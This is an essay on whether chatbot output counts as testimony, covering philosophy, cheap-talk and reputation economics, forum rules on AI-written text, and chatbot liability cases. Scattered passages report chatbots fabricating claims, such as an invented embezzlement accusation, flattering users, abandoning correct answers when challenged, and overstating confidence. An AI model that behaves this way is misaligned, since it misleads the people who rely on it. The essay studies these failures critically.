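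The argument is more convincing about what happens when a machine is wrong. Sparrow and Flenady give the example of an AI system that only lists targets, which soldiers then routinely attack, so that its lists in effect determine whom the soldiers kill. If a target turns out to be a mistake, "the machine said so" may excuse the person who relied on it but does not justify the claim. It may also be unfair to blame someone who could not check the output. Sparrow and Flenady therefore think that communities cannot remove this gap in responsibility. They can only manage it by settling who is qualified to vouch for which machines and revising those decisions later, as judges revise precedents.

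They also point out that ChatGPT could report that red things are coloured but could not stop at a red light. This part of their case is weaker now, because some systems act on what they report. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* describes a model that writes a function, runs it and revises the code when a test fails. But nobody can punish such a system for a bad revision, so the point about responsibility still holds.

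Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, also conclude that current models cannot assert, but they set a more specific test. An asserter's statements must have the function of describing how things are, and the people it deals with must be able to sanction it when it gets things wrong. A model trained only to predict the next word fails the first requirement. Further training for correctness may let it meet that requirement, but it still fails the second.

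*Chatting with Bots* explains Butlin and Viebahn's view that a source can be sanctioned only if listeners keep track of its credibility, the source is sensitive to this, and losing credibility is bad for it. Users can keep track of a chatbot's accuracy, and training on human ratings may make a model sensitive to such judgements. But Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer that cleans and recalibrates itself after users press a button enough times to report wrong readings. It responds to complaints, but they don't punish it, because a thermometer has no interests. Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have to be conscious, or to care about something, to have interests. Their verdict could therefore change if such a system appeared, whereas Sparrow and Flenady think machines can never be responsible.

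### Text that nobody stands behind

A similar argument has already influenced the rules of LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI. The LessWrong writer TsviBT argued in *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025) that readers care about the thinking behind a text as well as its words. In TsviBT's view, people who publish a claim should stake some reputation on it, so that others can record how often they are right about subjects such as mathematics or handling emotions. Readers should also be able to question them, by asking for examples or for the possibilities they considered and rejected. For example, if David wants to ostracise Alice because Carol calls her a liar and Bob calls her a cheat, he needs to know whether Carol and Bob are both relying on Eve. TsviBT complains that model text consists of unsourced summaries of a rough consensus, with no thinker behind them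 to question.

A user can ask a chatbot follow-up questions and get fluent replies. But the complaint is stronger when someone publishes a model's text as their own, because questions then go to a person who never had the thoughts in it. TsviBT says this would be just as bad if models had minds, since the text still wouldn't be the testimony of the person who posted it. This part of the argument is about people passing off someone else's words, and it doesn't depend on any theory of what machines are.

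TsviBT also argues against publishing such text whether or not it contains something surprising. If it does, someone who hasn't investigated the surprising part doesn't know enough to publish it, and someone who has could write something better. If it doesn't, TsviBT sees no reason to publish it. But reference works are full of unsurprising statements. A specialist in Icelandic history should find little new in an encyclopedia's entry on Iceland, which is useful because it summarises what specialists already agree on.

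LessWrong later adopted a rule that draws on the essay. The site's earlier guideline asked people who used AI for writing help to spend at least a minute on every 50 words and to leave out anything they hadn't verified. The new rule requires authors to put model output in labelled blocks that identify the model. This includes text that a model wrote and a person revised, and text that a person wrote and a model substantially revised. The rule exempts light editing, code, and facts that an author found with a model's help. The announcement gives a practical reason for the rule. If a reader asks why an author is so confident of a claim, it is a poor answer to say that they didn't write the sentence and, on rereading it, aren't so confident.

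One commenter, who dictates drafts and has a model tidy them, asked whether authors could declare that they stood by a piece as much as if they had written it. This is close to the vouching that Sparrow and Flenady describe. The reply was that people, including some of the site's established users, are surprisingly bad at judging whether such a declaration is true of them. The EA Forum (2026), a site for people interested in effective altruism, had similar trouble when it asked authors to disclose their use of AI. Some made unnecessary disclosures, while others posted low-effort generated text and claimed to have substantially edited and endorsed it. In July 2026 the forum switched to automatic labels that rely on an AI-text detector.

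This is informal evidence from two websites, but it suggests a problem with relying on vouching. A person can accept responsibility for a machine's claims in a few seconds, and doing so tells readers very little unless that person has also checked the claims.

### Fake testimony and bullshit

In 2015, Elizabeth Fricker applied the phrase "fake testimony" to automated station announcements, which sound like a person making statements. *Real and Fake Testimony*, a talk at Oxford (Fricker 2023), extended the phrase to Siri, Alexa and ChatGPT, whose output does what its creators want by mimicking an act of communication that does not take place. Fake testimony in this sense may still be accurate. *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony* (Freiman 2024) quotes Fricker's remark that a traveller who finds out that a machine is speaking still has the same basis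 for believing the announcement. That seems right for trains, because a railway company keeps a timetable and feeds it to the machine. A chatbot's statement about a treaty may have nothing comparable behind it, and Fricker's talk treated how far fake testimony can spread information as a further question.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater made a harsher charge in *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), using the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A liar pays attention to the truth to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter doesn't care whether a statement is true as long as it has the right effect. Hicks, Humphries and Slater prefer the word to "hallucination", which suggests that a model normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, when the same process produces both its true and its false statements. Magnus's claim that chatbots have no concern for truth is much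 the same charge.

This is probably fair as a description of motives, because a model may well have none, but it proves less about accuracy. People distrust a human bullshitter because he wants something other than truth, such as applause, and will say false things to get it. A thermometer has no concern for truth either, but its makers designed it to follow the temperature. A chatbot will behave like Frankfurt's bullshitter to the extent that its graders rewarded answers they liked over correct ones.

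Chatbots also apologise when users correct them, but *Chatbot apologies* argues that this is not taking responsibility, even if chatbots can make assertions. To apologise, one must regard the mistake as one's own, and a chatbot produces "I" only because its training text contains so much first-person language. *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models* (2026) draws on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas to argue, similarly, that a chatbot adapts to what users type without reflecting on the norms it ought to follow.

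### Reliability without a responsible speaker

Lackey answers views that focus on the speaker's state of mind with the example of a consistent liar named Bertha. Brain damage makes Bertha misperceive animals consistently, so whenever she sees a deer, she believes it is a horse. She also lies about animals consistently, so whenever she believes she has seen a horse, she says she saw a deer. The two faults cancel out, and her reports are nearly always true. Lackey holds that what matters is whether the statement is reliable, so a listener with good reason to accept Bertha's report can learn from it that there was a deer, even though Bertha doesn't know this and says it insincerely.

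The case is far-fetched, and anyone who discovered how Bertha produces her reports would worry that one of her faults might go away without the other. But it shows that sincerity and knowledge are not necessary in principle. It doesn't show that chatbots give testimony, and Lackey denies that they can. According to Freiman, Lackey restricts testimony to persons, who have intentions, desires and goals.

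Whether an output is testimony and whether someone is justified in believing it are separate questions. Gossip from an unreliable neighbour is testimony that a listener may not be justified in believing, while a reading from a well-tested thermometer can justify belief without being testimony. *The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* separates the two questions sharply, arguing that a model's output has no meaning at all and then explaining how people can still use it to acquire true beliefs and even knowledge.

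Sparrow and Flenady would say that people overlook the gap because somebody has usually vouched for a device before anyone relies on it. Manufacturers do this for most thermometers. But suppose someone finds an unmarked thermometer and tests it in melting ice and then in boiling water. If it reads correctly both times, the finder has some reason to believe its next reading, and nobody else has to answer for it. *Taking It Not at Face Value* (Iizuka, 2024) summarises Ernest Sosa's account, on which the instrument must be reliable and the user must have some non-arbitrary basis for assuming so, such as repeated good results or what others say about it.

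Computer-checked proofs are a purer example. Every step is written in a formal language, and a small program confirms that it follows from fixed rules. The check is the same whether the proof came from an honest mathematician, a liar or a language model. Readers still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the theorem they care about and that the checking program works, but they can rerun the program or use a different one, so nobody has to answer for the proof.

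Most chatbot answers don't come with a check like this. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* compares two sources for the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". One is a laboratory test whose logs and standards could expose an error, and the other is a language model that produces the figure because such numbers are typical of this kind of text. The sentence means the same in both cases, and the model may be right, but the way it produced the figure gives the reader much less reason to believe it. The comparison with thermometers shows that a machine can justify belief without a responsible speaker, but it doesn't show that any given chatbot does.

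The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a compromise between reductionism and its rivals. The listener needs only modest reasons, enough that relying on the source is not irrational, and the source must in fact be reliable. This compromise could be adapted to machines.

A reader's judgement can make up for some unreliability. Iizuka supposes that 60% of a chatbot's answers are true, and that a reader recognises 90% of the true answers as true and 90% of the false ones as false. Out of 100 answers, the reader accepts 54 of the 60 true ones and only 4 of the 40 false ones, so about 93% of the resulting beliefs are true. But this assumes the reader has very good judgement. A reader who was right only 60% of the time would accept 36 true answers and 16 false ones, and only 69% of the resulting beliefs would be true. Iizuka adds that nobody yet knows whether people notice the signs of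 a machine's mistakes, especially when they start treating it as a person.

### New categories and defences of machine speech

In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) argues that neither theories of instruments nor theories of testimony fit chatbots, and proposes a third category, "technology-based beliefs". Theories of instruments explain how a driver learns from a fuel gauge, where the fuel in the tank moves the needle, but they focus on the device and the driver's eyesight and leave out the content of sentences. Theories of testimony deal with sentences but assume a human speaker.

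The 2024 paper adds "AI-testimony", whose three main conditions are that the output states or implies a proposition, that an AI generated it with no other human directly involved, and that receiving it feels much like hearing the same thing from a person. A defibrillator's recorded instructions don't count because no AI generated them, and a text message read aloud by a phone doesn't count if the recipient's brother wrote it. Responsibility for the truth of the output falls on the many people and institutions behind the system, and Freiman leaves open how they should share it.

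The definition is incomplete as an account of knowledge. Under it, someone gains knowledge by AI-testimony if those conditions hold and the proposition is true. Taken literally, this would count a chatbot's lucky guess about a treaty as knowledge. Freiman presumably expects a theory of justification to fill the gap, but that is the part a user most needs. In the master's thesis *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) objects more generally that revising concepts does little to answer questions such as when to rely on a chatbot. Bell would rather reason about chatbots as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they are, and keep track of where the comparison fails.

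Iizuka classifies beliefs by what the reader does with a chatbot's output. A reader who takes the output at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, while one who interprets it regards the chatbot as an instrument. People rarely take a clock at face value. When it shows 1:55:06, they conclude that it is about 1:55, so a small error does no harm. In the same way, a reader who knows that a model often gets exact dates slightly wrong might read "1894" as "some time in the 1890s". This classification is more practical than arguments about what chatbots are, because readers can choose how to take an answer.

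Other writers argue that chatbots really do say things. *Chatting with Bots* points out that people who worry about hallucination already assume that some outputs present things as facts, since nobody minds a false sentence in a story they asked a chatbot to write. Chatbots also defend, explain and withdraw their claims, as speakers should. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that chatbots' utterances have meanings and can be true or false. Weng Hong (2026), in *How is "AI testimony" possible?*, starts from Freiman and defends a "technological testimony" that is not modelled on human beings. Marsili takes a pluralist view, on which machine utterances satisfy different conceptions of assertion to different degrees.

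Most of these defences stop short of saying that a machine can answer for its claims. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) calls models genuine participants in linguistic practice but denies that they have the kind of agency that responsible speakers have. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) denies that present models can assert, but criticises the quick argument that they can't because they have no beliefs or intentions. An opponent could grant all of that and still hold that models do something very like asserting. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* presents a dilemma in which either the machines do not speak or people need a broader notion of responsibility.

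Petruzella also draws on Brandom but is more favourable to chatbots than Sparrow and Flenady, arguing that people who treat a chatbot as an informant and rely on its answers have already given it some standing. Brandom thinks that standing depends on recognition, as when someone is a good chess player only if other good players recognise them as one. But Sparrow and Flenady stress that the recognition has to be mutual, so a speaker must also accept that listeners are entitled to criticise. If a chatbot withdraws a correct answer as readily as a false one whenever a user objects, it is hard to see this as accepting criticism.

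Another proposal is that someone else speaks through the machine. Philip Nickel compares this to a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour, where the request is the father's even though the daughter says the words. Butlin and Viebahn also allow that AI can produce proxy assertions for people. This makes sense when a company uses a chatbot to announce its opening hours. *Chatting with Bots* objects that most conversations with chatbots have no clear equivalent of the father. When a user asks about a treaty, nobody at the company has seen the answer or, perhaps, even heard of the treaty.

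### An encyclopedia article as a test

The assurance view applies easily to an encyclopedia entry signed by a historian, because the historian answers for what it says. It is harder to apply to a Wikipedia article, where it can be unclear who answers for a claim. One volunteer may have written a sentence about Iceland's 1944 referendum, another may have corrected the figures, and a third may have moved it under a new heading, without any of them having read the whole article.

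Perhaps the group is responsible. Deborah Tollefsen argued in 2007 that groups can testify, and that a group's testimony isn't always just the testimony of its members. For example, a committee can publish a compromise report that no member would have written alone or entirely believes. In 2009, Tollefsen asked whether Wikipedia's entries are statements by individual contributors or by the community as a whole. But a committee accepts responsibility at a definite moment, when it approves its report for publication, while a Wikipedia article usually changes with each edit without anyone approving the whole.

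Alternatively, the editors could be mediators. Claveau and Turbide, in *Mediated Testimony, or the Epistemology of Reporting the Words of Others*, add a mediator to the usual pair of speaker and hearer, and their examples include journalism and search engines. An editor who cites a date from a historian's book would fit this description, since the historian is responsible for the date and the editor for reporting it correctly. A chatbot that searches and links to its sources resembles such a mediator, but it cannot take responsibility for reporting them correctly. A chatbot that answers from training alone has blended so many people's words that the reader cannot trace the date to a particular historian.

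Neither account covers a Wikipedia sentence that has no citation and that nobody remembers adding. Readers still seem justified in believing it if they have good evidence that such sentences are usually right. Anyone who accepts this cannot dismiss a chatbot's answers merely because no one takes responsibility for them, but they can ask for equally good evidence that those answers are usually right.

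Supporters of the responsibility view can fairly reply that Wikipedia has many people whom a reader can question. A reader who doubts a date can object on the article's discussion page, and a volunteer may defend the sentence or remove it, even if no volunteer answers for the whole article. But these exchanges help later readers mainly by making the article more likely to be right, so someone who cared only about reliability would value them just as much.

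## How reputation and penalties keep speakers accurate

Being answerable for a claim can make a speaker more accurate if lies and mistakes harm the speaker. Economists study this with models in which one party knows a fact, another has to act on it, and the two may want different things. The hardest case is when the speaker can say anything without penalty and the listener cannot check it.

### Talk that costs nothing

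Economists call this cheap talk. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey a rough range, but not the exact fact.

A small example shows why. It has the same proportions as one in Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4*, from an MIT course. A roofer inspects a roof and learns that it needs 0, 4, 8 or 12 hours of work. The owner thinks these four amounts are equally likely and will pay for as many hours as she expects the roof to need. The roofer wants to be paid for 3 hours more than the roof needs, and he likes the job less the further the paid hours are from that number.

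Suppose a roof is equally likely to need 0, 4, 8 or 12 hours of work, and the roofer wants to be paid for 3 hours more than it needs. If the owner believed every report, a roofer who admitted that a roof was sound would get no work and be 3 hours short of what he wants. By claiming 4 hours, he would be only 1 hour over, so he would exaggerate. An owner who understands this cannot take "4 hours" at face value, but she can believe a vaguer report. If he says only whether the roof needs work, she will respond to "yes" by paying for 8 hours, the average of 4, 8 and 12. If the roof is sound, he would now rather tell the truth and be 3 hours short than lie and be 5 hours over. If it needs work, he is better off saying yes. The owner therefore learns something from his report, even though making it costs him nothing.

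If the roofer wanted no more than 2 extra hours, he could honestly report the exact number. If he wanted more than 4, he would say that every roof needed work, and the owner would learn nothing. Roofers also have no reason to choose their words carefully if owners ignore whatever they say, so the owners are right to ignore them.

Wolitzky also works through a case where the fact is a number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, and the speaker wants the listener to act as if it were higher by b. With two possible messages, the dividing line between them falls at 1/2 − 2b. If b is 0.1, the speaker can credibly say only whether the fact is above or below 0.3, and once b reaches 0.25, the speaker can't credibly convey anything. The low message is more precise because it covers less of the range. This fits the common habit of giving extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's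 interest.

Even a speaker who doesn't care about the truth can be informative. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two products and earns the same from selling either. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But the seller has no strong reason to be truthful either, so a slight private preference for one product might be enough to determine which one the seller recommends.

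Most false statements have some bad consequence for the speaker. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a range from cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, to disclosure in which a speaker can stay silent but cannot lie. *Cheap talk models* (2025), a set of lecture slides on company reporting, places American companies' formal announcements of major events near the disclosure end because outsiders can partly verify them. Managers' earnings forecasts are nearer to cheap talk because a "safe harbor" rule gives them some legal protection.

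### The value of being believed next time

Speakers who expect to deal with the same listeners again have more to lose. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a listener who is unsure of a source's motives and can judge them only by what the source does. A source becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information. Sobel also described when a source benefits from exploiting that credibility with a lie.

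Suppose the writer of an investment newsletter could make 100 by recommending a worthless share. Her readers' trust is worth 20 a month to her for as long as it lasts. Later income counts for less, partly because the newsletter might close, so she multiplies it by a discount factor of 0.9 for each month she has to wait. Her future credibility is then worth 20 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.9² and so on, which adds up to 20 × 0.9 ÷ (1 − 0.9), or 180. If readers who catch her lying never believe her again, honesty pays when:

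chance of detection × value of future credibility > gain from lying

The chance of detection must therefore exceed 100 ÷ 180, or about 56%. With a discount factor of 0.95, her future credibility would be worth 380, and a 27% chance of detection would keep her honest. With a factor of 0.8, it would be worth only 80, and she would lie even if she were certain to be caught.

This writer is honest because her readers would punish a lie. *Lecture 9* (Wolitzky, 2024) distinguishes this incentive from the wish to influence what others believe about one's motives. *Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) gives an example of the second kind, in which a trade union club chooses a chairman for each of five terms. A dull candidate is worth 0.5 to the members per term. A more effective one is worth 1 if he follows the policy they want and 0 if he doesn't, and they think there is a one-in-three chance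 he shares their aims. For a single term, they would choose the dull candidate.

Over five terms, the members choose the effective candidate for the first four. If he secretly prefers another policy, he still does what they want for three terms because he values the office. In the fourth he is as likely to follow their policy as his own, and in the fifth he does as he likes. The members gain from his good behaviour in the first three terms, but they learn nothing about his aims from it. A chairman who shared their aims would have behaved the same way, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Good behaviour in the fourth term has a ratio of 2 and raises the probability that he shares their aims from a third to a half. Similarly, a long record of accuracy can show that a source's incentives are working without showing what the source would do if they stopped working.

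A very good reputation can even make lying safer. In *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty*, Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti (2022) model an institution, such as a health agency that warns about infection. The agency always wants people to take precautions, while the public wants to take them only when the risk is high. People learn after each warning whether it was justified, but they don't know whether the agency is strategic or follows a fixed, mostly truthful rule. In the equilibrium that is best for the strategic agency, it lies whenever its reputation is very high. The public still follows its advice, which is reasonable because the agency is very probably the mostly truthful kind. The model is stylised, though Mathevet and colleagues mention Volkswagen's emissions scandal as anecdotal evidence of something similar.

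### Trust as a judgement about interests

The political theorist Russell Hardin based his account of trust on such incentives. In *Internet Capital* (Hardin, 2004), one person trusts another when they have an ongoing relationship and the first is confident that the second wants it to continue. The second person then has a reason to take the first person's interests into account, and Hardin says that they "encapsulate" those interests in their own. The trusted person may still let the other down. Hardin's truster needs only to judge what the other person stands to lose, and does not have to rely on their good will as Baier's does.

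On this account a reputation is mainly a guide to the future. Hardin thinks people are usually mistaken to treat it as an estimate of character based on past conduct. The Philadelphia merchant John Wanamaker promised full refunds with no questions asked when nearly all sellers left buyers to look after themselves. He was investing in later sales. Hardin doesn't count this as trust, because a merchant has no close relationship with each customer. Customers rely instead on the merchant being competent enough to understand that the shop needs them to come back.

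Reputation can matter even when the same customer never returns. *Giving Gossips Their Due* gives the example of a wedding caterer, who may never serve the same couple again but knows that they will talk to other people. A reputation can also outlast the people who earned it. A summary of Kreps's (1990) book chapter on corporate culture credits him with separating a reputation from the person or firm behind it. Someone who buys a respected name then has a reason to protect it.

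### When the incentive fails or rewards the wrong thing

These incentives depend on somebody detecting the falsehood. If the newsletter's readers detected only one false tip in ten, the writer would face an expected loss of 18 for a gain of 100. Hardin observes that students often can't judge whether their teachers are competent, but can judge how entertaining they are. A teacher who cared only about reputation among students would therefore work on being entertaining.

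Sources who are about to leave have little reason to protect their credibility. This is why the union chairman does as he likes in the fifth term. Hardin expects these "endgame effects" to be more common online, where people can disappear at any moment. He concludes that only a lasting institution, such as a large retailer, can expect people to judge it by its reputation on the internet. He uses the web mainly to discover facts, which he can then check in newspapers and encyclopedias.

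*Getting to trustworthiness but not necessarily to trust*, a chapter about the news media, distinguishes audiences that reward truth-seeking from those that reward confirmation of their identity. An outlet with the second kind of audience has a great deal at stake, but accuracy doesn't protect it, because it can lose trust by correctly reporting an unwelcome fact.

A similar problem can arise even when an adviser wants exactly what the listener wants. In *Political correctness*, Morris models such an adviser, who is afraid of seeming biased. Suppose an economist concludes that a welfare programme is failing, but knows that someone hostile to all such programmes would say the same. To avoid being mistaken for that person, the economist may say that the programme works. Morris shows that if advisers care enough about their reputation, their advice conveys no information. They may care about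 it for a good reason, which is that they want people to listen to their advice later.

Penalties can also stop people from saying true things. Frost-Arnold's *Trustworthiness and Truth* examines proposals to hold people accountable for what they post online by making them use their real names. Women in Egypt use a site called HarassMap to report street harassment anonymously, and people in Mexico have used Twitter to report on violence by drug cartels, which have murdered some citizen journalists. Many of these people would say nothing if they had to give their names. Readers would then miss their reports and their corrections of other people's mistakes.

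Exposing only those who seem suspicious may not help. In 2011 Tom MacMaster, an American man living in Edinburgh, was found to be writing the widely read blog *A Gay Girl in Damascus*. Bloggers and journalists spent six days finding him and corrected a falsehood, but some of them had doubted the blog because they didn't think a woman could live openly as a lesbian in Damascus. A gay Syrian blogger who had helped expose the hoax then hid his own sexuality on social media, because the attention had made such blogs riskier to write. Frost-Arnold argues that when investigators pursue whatever looks surprising, people who need anonymity learn to avoid surprising claims, including true ones.

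Frost-Arnold acknowledges that anonymity also protects people who harass these same groups, and that without rules of civility it may bring no net benefit. The argument rests on individual cases and a few experiments, so it doesn't show how much true speech such penalties suppress. But it points to a condition that the newsletter calculation leaves out. Penalties make speech more accurate only if they fall more heavily on false statements than on true ones, and the cartels punish reporters for accurate reports.

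### What a chatbot and its developer can lose

If a chatbot gives the wrong year for a treaty and a user copies it into a report, the user bears most of the loss. The chatbot has no income or career to lose, and it doesn't suffer if the user never comes back.

Salonen and Wiberg list the economist Robert Wilson's four conditions for reputation to matter. There must be several parties, and one of them must have private information that persists, must act repeatedly, and must be unable to commit in advance to what it will do. A chatbot nearly meets these conditions, since it answers many people many times and has lasting strengths and weaknesses that they can't see. But Wilson also says that reputation influences behaviour because the party foresees how today's action will affect what others expect tomorrow and chooses with that in mind. An ordinary conversation doesn't change the underlying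 model, so if one user catches it in an error, it will be no more careful with the next. Some chatbots keep notes about a user between conversations, but they have nothing to gain or lose from what the notes contain.

A new version of an AI system may have different weaknesses, and blaming it for the old version's mistakes gives it no incentive to be accurate. The developer's name, however, carries over. Like Wanamaker, the developer needs customers to return, and it may also face lawsuits. Readers who trust a new version because of the developer's name are relying on the company's interest in protecting that name.

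A developer's financial interest in accuracy is real, but it may hardly apply to a single answer. Suppose an AI system gives wrong dates for minor treaties in 10 million answers a year, and its developer could prevent these mistakes for $1 million. If users notice 1% of the mistakes, and one in a hundred of those who notice cancels a subscription, the company loses 1,000 customers. If each is worth $180, the loss is $180,000, which is less than the cost of prevention. If users noticed half of the mistakes, the company would lose 50,000 customers worth $9 million, and prevention would be well worth the cost.

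The figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any company that answers billions of questions. Its reputation depends on mistakes that many people notice, and an error about an obscure treaty will rarely be one of them. A historian who signs an encyclopedia entry on that treaty has much more to lose by getting the date wrong. But the company can correct a whole class of mistakes for all its users at once, and outside testers can publish error rates that no single user would notice. Published error rates give the company more reason to avoid errors, provided that customers pay attention to them. If customers prefer flattering answers, the company has a reason to supply those instead, and training on users' ratings can also push a model toward flattery.

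Having no stake also removes some reasons to lie. The chatbot earns nothing from extra hours on the roof, and a version that its developer will withdraw tomorrow has no credibility to exploit for gain today. The developer may still have its own interests, such as having the chatbot recommend its products, in which case the user is in much the same position as the roof's owner.

Cheap-talk models assume that the speaker knows the truth, so they don't fit every wrong answer. Srivastava, Mylovanov and Vohra (2024) point out that this assumption excludes Frankfurt's bullshitter, and they study a speaker who is no better informed than the listener. A chatbot with no reliable text about a treaty to draw on is in a similar position. Even if its goals matched the user's exactly, it would have no date to pass on. A person with something to lose would at least have a reason to look the date up or admit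 not knowing it.

### Whether the stake matters in itself

One view is that a source should have something to lose, however accurate it is. In *LLM-generated text is not testimony*, TsviBT asks people to stake their reputation on what they publish, and compares disowning a false claim as only a model's output to false accounting. TsviBT also argues that people have some moral right to face their accusers and to have them testify "under penalty of perjury". On this view, a stake is partly something speakers owe to the people they might harm, and a chatbot's accusations would lack it even if they were right as often as a careful person's.

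The other view treats having something to lose as one cause of accuracy among several. Frost-Arnold judges accountability by whether it leads people to more true beliefs and fewer false ones, and cites experiments in which people were honest without any threat of punishment. Mazar, Amir and Ariely found that people cheated less after reflecting on their own moral values or reading a code of ethics, even when nobody could catch them. Gneezy found that people were less willing to lie when the lie gained them little and cost someone else a lot. These results count against the view that people are honest only out of self-interest, but they don't explain what could replace these moral motives in a language model, which has no career to protect and may have no conscience.

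TsviBT observes that people with no special reason to seem knowledgeable will generally just say they don't know when asked about seventeenth-century Spain. This also fits the second view, since having almost nothing at stake seems to make it easier for them to be honest. TsviBT found models much less likely to say they don't know, though this was one person's experience up to 2025, mainly with questions about reproductive biology.

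For someone who only wants the date of a treaty, the second view is more convincing. If an encyclopedia and a chatbot had the same likelihood ratio for such dates, the publisher's fear of embarrassment wouldn't make the encyclopedia's date more probable. But readers seldom know the ratio, and knowing what a publisher stands to lose can help them estimate it. A publisher that would lose sales over careless entries has a reason to take care even with entries a given reader has never tested. Readers need some other reason to expect the same care from a chatbot on questions they haven't tested.

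The first view is stronger when a statement can harm someone. If a chatbot wrongly says that a colleague faked her qualifications, and a manager repeats it, the colleague can demand an explanation and an apology from the manager. She can demand them from the chatbot too, but it loses nothing by apologising or by repeating the accusation to the next person who asks.

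## Who answers for a false statement: courts, auditors and standards

If a manager repeats a chatbot's false claim that a colleague faked her qualifications, the colleague can sue the manager. Having heard it from a chatbot is a poor excuse for spreading a damaging claim without checking it. Suing the company that made the chatbot is harder. Courts have only recently begun to decide when a company is liable for what its language model writes, and they disagree.

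### How the law reaches human sources

Defamation is, roughly, a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. In the United States, the injured person usually also has to show that the speaker was at fault. A private person often has to show negligence, meaning that the speaker took less care than a reasonable publisher would have. Politicians, celebrities and other public figures have to show "actual malice", which despite its name means that the speaker knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it.

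Negligence law also covers some careless statements that harm the people who rely on them, as when a surveyor misses rotten beams and tells a buyer the house is sound. Licensed professionals can lose the right to practise, and newspapers and journals publish corrections. In 1998 the *Lancet* published a paper by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues that suggested a link between a childhood vaccine and autism. The journal retracted it in 2010, and a few months later Britain's General Medical Council struck Wakefield off the medical register. Both penalties came too late for parents who had already believed the paper, though they may have made other doctors more careful.

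These penalties do not apply to most of what an encyclopedia contains. If an entry gives the wrong year for a minor treaty, nobody's reputation suffers and probably nobody loses money. The law gives publishers a reason to be careful mainly about living people and advice that readers will act on.

American law also treats online hosts differently from publishers. A company that prints an encyclopedia can be liable for what its contributors write. But under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, nobody who provides or uses an "interactive computer service" counts as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. This protects the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia. In 2008, for example, a New Jersey court dismissed a literary agent's claims against the foundation over her Wikipedia entry. Section 230 does not protect the volunteer who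 wrote the offending sentence, so the subject of an article can sue that person if she can find out who it was.

Section 230 is much less certain to protect a chatbot's developer, because no other person wrote the answer. The statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, which seems to describe the developer well. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the law, have said it does not cover text that an AI generates. A developer could reply that a summary of other people's web pages is still their information. That is plausible when the summary is accurate, but much less so when the model has made something up. According to Search Engine Journal's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer*, published in October 2026, no American court has squarely decided the question.

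### An airline's chatbot

The best-known case about a chatbot's bad advice came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied within the week, but the airline refused to refund the difference.

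The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treated a misleading statement by the airline's chatbot as negligent misrepresentation. The claim required that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that the statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline made it negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this reliance caused a loss. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for all the information there.

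Air Canada also pointed out that the correct rule was on a linked page. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should check one part of its website against another, or why they should trust the linked page more than the chatbot. It ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including interest and fees.

The ruling does not bind other courts, and it may not concern a language model. The conversation took place weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. But the reasoning doesn't depend on the technology. Sparrow and Flenady worry that nobody is answerable for a machine's statements, but the tribunal decided that the airline was. This was fairly easy to decide because the chatbot was describing Air Canada's policy to one of its customers. Responsibility is harder to assign when a general-purpose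 chatbot makes a claim about a stranger.

### Defamation by a language model

In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT first replied that it couldn't open the link. After further requests, it produced a summary containing a fabricated claim that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the claim was false and never published it, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

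The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025 without a trial, for three separate reasons. First, a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invented things, had seen repeated warnings, and knew that the lawsuit was more recent than the model's training data. Second, Walters had not shown fault. The court considered Walters a public figure and found no evidence of actual malice. Walters had not shown negligence either, having offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. Walters argued that releasing a program known to make things up was negligent, but the court replied that this rule would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however much care it took. Third, Walters admitted suffering no loss.

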